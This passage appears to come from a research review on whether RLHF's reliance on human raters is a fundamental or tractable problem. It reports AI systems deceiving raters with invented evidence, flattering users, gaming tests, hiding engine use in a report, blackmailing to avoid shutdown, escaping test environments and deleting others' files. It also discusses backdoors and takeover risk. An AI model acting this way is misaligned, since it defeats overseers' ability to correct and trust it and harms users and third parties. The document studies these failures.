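| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

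With the first reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented statistics and other evidence that raters found convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

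But the raters never had time to judge the passages properly. A passage of about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Small groups of people with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers, so people can do this task. The raters therefore failed mostly because they were rushed. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead of the substitutes, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

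### Stories cut short

The experiment also had more basic faults in its code. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found them while trying to build on the experiment, and described them in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code didn't give the reward models the passage at all.

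So the policy usually had no way to determine the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check the policy's answer. Training could therefore only teach the policy to sound convincing. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. With the full passage available, answering correctly was a good way to earn reward.

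They also ran a version that restored what had been cut but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer counted this as reward hacking because accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. However, flat accuracy doesn't rule out the original effect, in which approval rose while accuracy barely moved.

The rerun covered only the questions with the general reward model and didn't include human raters. The coding experiment had milder faults. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

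Wen and colleagues said they withheld information from raters deliberately, since real raters can't read a long article to check every answer. Some real ratings are probably made under the same limit. But withholding information makes the result an example of partial observability, which the 2023 survey labels tractable. It also fits the prediction by Lang and colleagues that a policy will learn to look good when its rater can't see what matters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about raters who see everything and still can't tell good work from bad.

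### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a simpler failure. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In one of these studies, from 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic under ordinary prompts. Their test of whether the model could mislead people was less natural, because they told it to deceive its raters.

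A rater who prefers an answer because it repeats their own mistake could often have caught the mistake by looking up the facts. Developers can reduce this bias by choosing raters more carefully or asking them to check claims. It can occur even when the model is no more capable than the rater, although a more capable model may flatter in subtler ways.

The best-known case in a public product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy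 in check.

A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen. Let $w$ be the weight on users' clicks:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{clicks}}$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer gets a higher combined reward as long as $w$, the weight on clicks, is below 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

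Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. People had noticed the problem, so the episode is mostly evidence of careless use of feedback. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users' clicks from ratings by people hired to judge answers. They agree that clicks have produced misleading behaviour in real products.

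Part of the problem would remain even with better raters, though. According to OpenAI, the update sometimes urged people to act impulsively. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting their job may give the response a thumbs-up, but neither they nor a careful expert knows yet how the decision will turn out. Christiano had expected since 2015 that people would have this trouble judging an action by its consequences. It can arise in an ordinary conversation, even without a superhuman model.

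### Training with fewer raters

While researchers were studying these failures, developers came to rely less on human ratings. One change was the growth of training on verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every check for task } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The check might compare a final answer with a known solution, or run a program against tests. Its result replaces the reward model's score, and the rest of reinforcement learning works much as before. A check takes few resources to run, flattery doesn't affect its result, and it can pass work that nobody on the project could have produced.

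The other change was AI feedback. A model receives two responses and a written principle, such as a rule about honesty, and picks the response that better follows the principle. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, as they would to human ones. People write the principles but don't have to rate individual responses.

Companies rarely publish how much each training signal counts. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and agreement with its written specification among the things it considers. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, gives an example from Anthropic, where he now leads alignment science. Some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. To stop such behaviour, his colleagues made example responses, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model,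 none of which was a new batch of human ratings. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 on, the blackmail rate was essentially zero.

In a few areas, automatic checking avoids the limits of human raters. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a model can't get an invalid proof past a working checker by making it long or persuasive. Somebody still has to state the theorem correctly, but that is much easier than following the proof.

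Most checks are weaker. Suppose a faulty program has an 80% chance of passing any given test, and the tests are independent. It would pass two tests 64% of the time, but it would pass 34, the average number in the benchmark Wen and colleagues used, only about once in 2,000 tries. Real tests overlap, and training selects for programs that pass them, so faulty programs would pass more often than this. Still, the calculation helps explain why rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests went so badly. That reward was an automatic check, so the coding half of the experiment is evidence about weak tests as well as about raters.

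Test writers are at a disadvantage because they have to anticipate wrong answers before seeing them, while raters judge finished answers. But developers use the same tests on every answer, so they can spend weeks writing them, which nobody could do for each rating. With verifiable rewards, training is therefore limited by how well the test writer, rather than a rater, can catch wrong answers, but the test writer has more time and better tools.

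Written principles help less with this problem, because a judge instructed to prefer correct proofs must still be able to recognise one. If an AI judge spots errors better than a person does, using it is a form of AI help for raters, and developers again face the question of how to know when to trust it.

Neither change has solved the original problem for work with no clear test of success, such as deciding which alignment experiments are worth running. Leike's team spent much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where quality is a matter of judgement, and made little progress. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had nothing to improve.

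### Cheating under automatic grading

Much of the worst behaviour of 2025 and 2026 appeared in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed the tests for its code, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 were frequently deceptive. Gleave's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained on companies' real coding tasks learned to sabotage alignment research. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

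These failures resemble the hypothetical cleaning robot that disables its own vision, and they can happen without a rater overlooking a mistake. Human ratings originally seemed likely to prevent this kind of failure, but developers made it important again by moving back towards automatic scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, defines cheating as any attempt to reach the goal by going outside the task or breaking its rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When staff accidentally set up an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

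More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI inferred that cheating depends heavily on how developers train each model. If so, the rise in cheating isn't an automatic result of models becoming more capable. But AISI also thinks more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, so the same rate of cheating could become more dangerous.

Instructions only partly prevent cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined every attempt. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But it made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's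 infrastructure.

These tests show what models do under automatic grading, but not which part of training taught them to do it, because the same models were also trained on human ratings and AI feedback. Sycophancy has also persisted, and people were still complaining about it after human ratings had become a smaller part of training. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from public posts by users. An AI classifier labelled 9.1% of them as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified and the categories overlap, so the exact shares mean little.

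### Gray Swan's comparison of models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios took place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Tampering with the scoring also counted as cheating.

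| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates, so cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training capable models with reinforcement learning. Rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that choices about training or model design make a large difference even within one company. This spread is good evidence that cheating that a test can detect is tractable in the survey's sense, meaning that developers can greatly reduce it with better methods.

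Gray Swan's comparison doesn't show which methods worked. The companies differ in their data, reward signals, model sizes and safety training, and Gray Swan didn't vary these one at a time. A low score could come from better checks, from AI feedback that penalises cheating, or from human ratings, so the comparison can't settle whether the old diagnosis of RLHF was right.

An average can also hide where a model cheats. A score of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats very rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters to someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

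The wording of a task also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier version of Astra that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess" and gave it access to a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and did not mention this in its final report. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as relying on its own thinking, Astra did not use the engine in any of five attempts, and lost. The first result might be cheating or a misunderstanding, although an honest player would probably have mentioned the engine.

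A more serious gap is undetected cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and both can be wrong. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in a task so that a program can detect with certainty when a model takes one. This gives a reliable count of the planted shortcuts a model takes, but it doesn't cover other kinds of cheating.

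Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly. Developers can still train against similar cheating, but a model might then learn to avoid only the kinds they can catch. That model would get the same excellent score as one that had stopped cheating altogether.

### Four readings of the same record

Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what it means. They include Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), and Leike, both of whom work at Anthropic. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave his view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), and Christiano gave his at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as reported by Forbes Australia.

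| Researcher | Date | View of current models | Main worry about later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | November 2025 | Pretty well aligned, and people can still check their work | Training on long real-world tasks will favour models that seek power |
| Leike | January 2026 | Much better aligned than in early 2025, and people can still understand them | People won't understand much of what the models do |
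| Barak | March 2026 | Still improving, although reliable human supervision has arguably ended | Alignment won't improve fast enough for the rising stakes |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Learning to game their grading | A high risk of an AI takeover within three years |

The clearest factual disagreement is over whether people can still supervise models reliably. Barak thinks we have arguably passed the point where safety can come from reliable, scalable human supervision, and that alignment has kept improving anyway. If so, one version of the prediction about RLHF, that alignment progress would level off at that point, has already failed. Barak attributes the continued improvement to models not scheming or colluding much, which lets developers use some models to monitor others.

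Hubinger and Leike think human ratings haven't yet been tested on model outputs that people can't understand. Hubinger says AI help is useful with long transcripts because there is so much to read, but nothing in them is fundamentally beyond people's understanding. Leike describes working under these conditions as doing alignment "on easy mode".

The two positions may be closer than they look. There is now too much work for people to check all of it, and AI monitors apparently check much of what people can't get to. But Barak's short essay gives no example of alignment methods succeeding on work that an expert couldn't judge even with plenty of time. The original prediction was mainly about such work, so I think the record so far shows that AI assistance has succeeded but doesn't refute the prediction.

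Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5 scored as better aligned than Sonnet 4.5, which scored much better than the models released in May 2025. But Anthropic also uses these results to guide its fixes, so Christiano's worry applies to them too. Training might improve the score more than the behaviour it is meant to measure.

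Leike partly answers the concern that models score well mainly because they notice they are being tested. Anthropic removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. If good scores had come mainly from recognising tests, removing the data should have made them worse. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one model and the kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic's auditors could provoke and recognise.

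Hubinger points out that all the cases of misalignment found so far have been easy to detect, often because the model wrote down its bad reasoning. This may be because current models are bad at hiding it. But we would only know about the cases we could detect, so we can't infer much from them about whether there are others.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the future. Hubinger is still most worried about training models on tasks that involve pursuing goals in the world over a long time, such as running a business. Such training would reward models for gaining money and influence. A model with its own long-term goals would also have a reason to behave well during training, so that training wouldn't change those goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming catastrophic. He thinks developers hadn't done enough of this training by late 2025 to find out whether it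 will.

This argument would hold even if the reward were a company's bank balance, measured perfectly, instead of human ratings. So switching to verifiable rewards wouldn't help, and might make things worse if it made such training cheaper. Hubinger therefore wants more research on AI-assisted oversight and interpretability, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding its thoughts from researchers who can examine its internals.

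Leike still wants a human-level automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence, and he expects that people can follow what it does. Barak rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the work over to AI, because progress will take many rounds of experiments and companies will be using AI for riskier tasks in the meantime. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people must keep studying the hard problems themselves, partly so they can judge the automated researcher's work.

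Another objection, from a reader's reply to Leike's essay, is that human researchers make different mistakes and correct one another's, whereas many copies of one model may share the same subtle errors of judgement. Those errors could affect every part of a project, including which results get plotted and which seem interesting, so people couldn't check them all separately. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results, which would catch chance findings but might miss a bias that all the copies share.

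Others are also divided, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but he thinks much will break down once models are far beyond human ability. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because he finds current models better aligned than he expected.

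Christiano's warning is the most urgent of the four. In 2023 he didn't know how soon RLHF's difficulties might become fatal. Now he thinks training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the difference. Leike agrees that models did this in early 2025, but thinks developers have shown they can correct it. His plan still needs automated researchers to become useful while people can follow their work, and he acknowledges there may be little time for that if AI research speeds up.

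## How priorities change if a classification is wrong

Researchers looking at the same evidence disagree about whether and when human ratings will fail. Funders have to choose projects anyway, so they need to know what they would lose if a classification were wrong and which projects would be worth doing either way.

### Where the effort goes now

Most people paid to work on alignment already work on something close to RLHF. In its yearly review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people worked on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, in the year to November 2025. This is mostly the job of the teams that turn a company's pretrained models into products. For weak-to-strong training, Arb Research estimates between 2 and 20.

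Published research is distributed very differently. The table shows how many papers and posts the review lists in some of its categories. The counts for debate, weak-to-strong training and supervising self-improving AI come from its section *Make AI solve it*, and the count for capability tests from *Evals* (2025).

| Category | Items listed |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 44 |
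| Tests of what models are capable of | 34 |
| Control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is hostile | 22 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 17 |
| Iterative alignment after pretraining | 16 |
| AI systems that supervise the improvement of other AI systems | 8 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Better human preference data | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 4 |

Iterative alignment has the most people but only 16 items here, presumably because companies leave much of this work unpublished. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. Arb Research thinks the field is growing by about 20% a year.

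The review doesn't total the funding, but some funders publish figures. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started an international fund that year. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Schmidt Sciences (2026) invited proposals for grants of up to $5 million, with a deadline in May.

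Open Philanthropy chose its 21 research areas partly because it doubted RLHF. It expected that sufficiently capable systems could subvert RLHF through reward hacking or by deceiving their overseers, but it thought other oversight methods could fail too, for example if AI systems learned to collude undetected. Doubts about raters alone don't explain the list. It included research on how models trick raters, but not among the eight areas Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund. Seven of the 21 areas were about making models more transparent, and proposals for entirely new ways to align superintelligence had to meet a higher bar.

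Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) cites the 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues for the known limitations of current methods, but doesn't use its two labels. It then asks when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and when they can't. Measuring that limit is a safer basis for funding than assuming an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement from July, has separate sections on specifying what a system is for, building it and verifying that it works. Priorities organized this way would still apply if researchers changed their minds about whether RLHF's problems are fundamental.

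### Four kinds of mistake

Researchers might misclassify a tractable problem as fundamental, or the reverse. They might also correctly identify a limit but expect to reach it sooner than they do, or fund an alternative that has the same limit. Each mistake affects the four main research bets differently.

| Mistake | AI help for raters | Weak-to-strong training | Interpretability | Automated alignment research |
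|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called fundamental, was tractable | Less urgent, still useful | Loses most of its value | Keeps its value | Gains |
| Called tractable, was fundamental | Gains if the assistant is reliable | Loses | Gains | Loses |
| Real, but comes later | Early work loses | Early work loses | Long-term work gains | Gains |
| Real, but the alternative shares it | Loses | Loses if models are deceptive | Keeps the most | Loses unless something else can check it |

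If better-paid raters with more time could judge most difficult work, weak-to-strong training would lose most of its purpose, because developers could buy good labels instead of training models on bad ones. AI help would still make rating cheaper. Automated alignment research would become more promising, because OpenAI's plan for it depended on people being able to judge the results. Interpretability would keep its main purpose, which doesn't depend on raters making mistakes.

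The reason the problem turned out to be tractable also matters. If AI assistants made it possible to rate difficult work, funding them was right even though the problem had been misclassified as fundamental.

The opposite mistake, calling a fundamental problem tractable, could do more harm because people may expect ordinary product work to solve it. Adversarial attacks are a plausible example. The survey called them tractable, though only marginally, and in March 2026 *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* still listed robustness to them as unsolved. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment on a model with a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. RLHF, training on good examples, and adversarial training together could fail to remove it.

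Partial observability could also be misclassified, if agents produce records too long for anyone to read. Raters would then make systematic mistakes, which are the kind that a student model in weak-to-strong training copies most easily. Automated researchers would be harder to supervise, because their long experiments produce such records. Interpretability would become more valuable, since a model's activations may contain signs of an error that its report leaves out. An AI assistant could read the whole record, but an attack that fools the policy might fool the assistant too.

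If the limit is real but comes later than expected, some research happens too early. Paul Christiano gave an example in the comments on his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected debate and breaking tasks into parts to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He thought this was the most compelling argument that early RLHF work had achieved little, since researchers could have worked on methods better suited to small models and returned to RLHF later.

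The same could be true of current experiments on AI help and weak-to-strong training. But a late limit would help long-term interpretability research. Open Philanthropy notes that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques. Automated alignment research would also benefit, because people would have longer to use it while they could still judge its results.

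Even if a limit of RLHF is real, it doesn't justify an alternative that fails for the same reason. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

One paper compared seven techniques, including RLHF, debate, weak-to-strong training and interpretability, with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One of the conditions is that work is no easier to judge than to produce. I think this would hurt AI-assisted rating and automated alignment research as well as ordinary RLHF. Another is that models become deceptive early in development, which would undermine weak-to-strong training because it relies on the student model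 being honest. A weakness specific to interpretability is that some of its methods fail if dangerous behaviour doesn't correspond to stable patterns inside the model.

A method whose weaknesses differ from RLHF's can be a better addition to it than a more reliable method. Suppose RLHF fails 20% of the time. A second method that fails 10% of the time, but only when RLHF does, leaves a 10% chance that both fail. One that fails 30% of the time, independently of RLHF, leaves a 6% chance. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, so it can identify possible shared weaknesses but can't measure how often the methods would fail together.

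### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $p$ be the chance that the limit on human ratings becomes a problem soon enough to matter. A funder can pay for better ratings or for preparations in case raters fail. Some preparations also improve ordinary training, for example by producing tools developers can use immediately.

| Choice | Payoff if the limit doesn't bite | Payoff if it does |
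|---|---|---|
| Improve ratings | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prepare, with few side benefits | 0.3 | 1 |
| Prepare, with large side benefits | 0.8 | 1 |

On average, the three choices are worth

$$V_{\text{ratings}} = 1-0.8p, \qquad V_{\text{few}} = 0.3+0.7p, \qquad V_{\text{large}} = 0.8+0.2p$$

If preparing has few side benefits, it is as good as improving ratings when $p = 0.7/1.5$, or about 0.47. Large side benefits lower the break-even point to 0.2. Two funders who disagree about how likely the limit is, one putting $p$ at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, would make opposite choices when the side benefits are few, but both would prepare when they are large.

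A funder who knew in advance whether the limit would take effect could always choose the option worth 1. With few side benefits, either choice is worth about 0.63 at break-even, so knowing the answer is worth 0.37. With large side benefits, either choice is worth 0.84 at break-even, so knowing the answer is worth 0.16. The answer is worth less at any other value of $p$, because the funder already has a reason to prefer one option. Side benefits can therefore matter more than a correct label, because they reduce the loss from a wrong choice.

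The preparation may be subject to the same limit. Suppose that, when the limit takes effect, there is a 50% chance that the preparation fails too and yields only 0.2. The break-even point then rises from 0.47 to 0.64 with few side benefits, and from 0.2 to 0.33 with large ones. A limit that takes effect later simply lowers $p$, because $p$ covers only limits that take effect in time to matter.

Real funders can also divide their money, and the first few researchers in a neglected area probably achieve more than the 501st in a crowded one. That is a reason to pay for some preparation even when $p$ is below the break-even point.

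Some of the four bets have clearer side benefits than others. AI critics already find bugs in ordinary code, and automated researchers have reduced known failures in existing models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes research aimed at building monitoring and control tools that have an immediate, measurable effect. Weak-to-strong training has not yet shown a clear gain on a production model.

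### Habryka and Christiano on the cost of usefulness

The side benefits that the example counts as good can also do harm, because making AI more useful can make it more profitable and so bring dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument against RLHF in his comments on Christiano's essay. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He also pointed out that OpenAI was the only capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF pipeline, not counting Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

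Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated examples and the other with RLHF, and in the comparisons he had seen, the RLHF model was only somewhat better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released before people had noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the time GPT-4 came out anyway.

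Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, including spending inside large companies. On that definition, Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI investment does. He also worried that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder.

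These estimates cover ChatGPT's whole effect. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would put RLHF's share close to zero, since he thought other training would have done nearly as well. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. Microsoft had apparently launched it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF didn't. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since the models could have differed in other ways.

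Christiano also argued that delay has drawbacks of its own. If developers hold back useful methods, people will underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realise their mistake. He expected most of the effective safety research to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he preferred gradual progress to a late rush. This argument is weaker if governments or companies would use the extra time to prepare.

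Habryka's objection is strongest for research that makes a new kind of product possible. A small improvement to ratings would probably add little to the work 500 people are already doing, but a reliable method for supervising long autonomous projects could do far more to expand what companies can sell, even if its inventors only wanted it for safety.

### Whether to leave RLHF to product teams

Companies have to make their models follow instructions to sell them, so they will work on RLHF whether or not safety researchers do. According to one argument, the few people who work mainly on safety should therefore study the problems they expect RLHF to leave unsolved. This argument depends only on product teams having no strong reason to solve those problems, so it applies even if the problems aren't fundamental.

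By that test, safety researchers shouldn't leave all of RLHF to product teams. Customers complain when a chatbot ignores instructions or writes code that won't run. But they may never notice a convincing wrong answer, and some of them enjoy flattery, so companies can make money without fixing these problems. Product teams also have less reason to aim for extremely low failure rates if an occasional failure costs them little.

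In his essay, Christiano wanted researchers to justify work on improving RLHF by explaining which important failure it addresses, and he didn't assume that every improvement helps with alignment. He remained enthusiastic about adversarial training and about combining human and AI feedback, although he expected both to also make commercial systems more useful.

If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, it is less clear why it was valuable for safety researchers to do it. Christiano's answer was that they did it before it mattered much commercially, which let work on the next step start sooner. He also thought they had encouraged developers to use a cleaner, more flexible method instead of a collection of improvised fixes. But his mistake about Curie weakens the case for the first benefit, because much of the next step had to wait for bigger models.

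### Experiments that could tell

Another reason Christiano gave for building RLHF was that finding out whether its difficulties are fundamental helps researchers decide what to work on. He thought much of the earlier alignment research addressed problems that RLHF solves, and was needed only if RLHF required an impractical number of ratings. The backflip experiment suggested that the number was practical, which left less reason to continue that research.

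An experiment can be worth running even if it isn't conclusive. In the worked example with few side benefits, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.22 at the break-even point, compared with 0.37 for a test that is always right.

One useful test would be to give raters work with known flaws, show them everything relevant, and vary their time and training. If their errors keep falling with more of both, the difficulty is mainly a lack of time and training. If expert raters stop improving while still missing many flaws, that is better evidence for a real limit on what raters can judge. Researchers could then train a policy on the ratings and see whether its accuracy falls as raters' approval rises. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether the limit was getting closer.

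Christiano's essay proposes training models to give more correct answers on tasks where overseers can't easily judge the results and training has no other feedback on the final outcome. Formal proofs would be a good way to test this. Researchers could train a model only on people's opinions of its proofs, keep the proof checker's verdicts hidden until the end, and then use them to count the valid proofs. They could compare plain ratings, AI-assisted ratings and weak-to-strong training on the same problems. Success wouldn't guarantee similar results on work with no formal rules, but failure would be a bad sign for harder work.

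Christiano also wanted research on failures that are rare compared with the amount of training data, which would test whether robustness is correctly classified as "tractable." To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries, a developer needs about 30,000 tries without a failure. He suggested using artificial tasks with deliberately small training sets so that researchers can study the problem at a smaller scale.

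He also proposed looking for clear cases where a model knows something but doesn't report it, or knows what people want and does something else. Another suggestion was to create models in the laboratory that turn on their overseers or show other signs of deception, so that researchers could check whether simple countermeasures work. Anthropic's auditing game with a hidden objective was an experiment of this kind, although a model trained to be deceptive may be easier to catch than one that becomes deceptive on its own.

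None of these experiments would show whether an alternative has the same blind spots as RLHF. To test that, researchers could give the same flawed work to unaided raters, assisted raters, debate judges and interpretability tools, and record which flaws each misses. Suppose raters and an AI critic each miss 20% of the flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the flaws will get past both. If 15% get past both, adding the critic reduces the share of missed flaws only from 20% to 15%, and the money might be better spent on a method that makes different mistakes.
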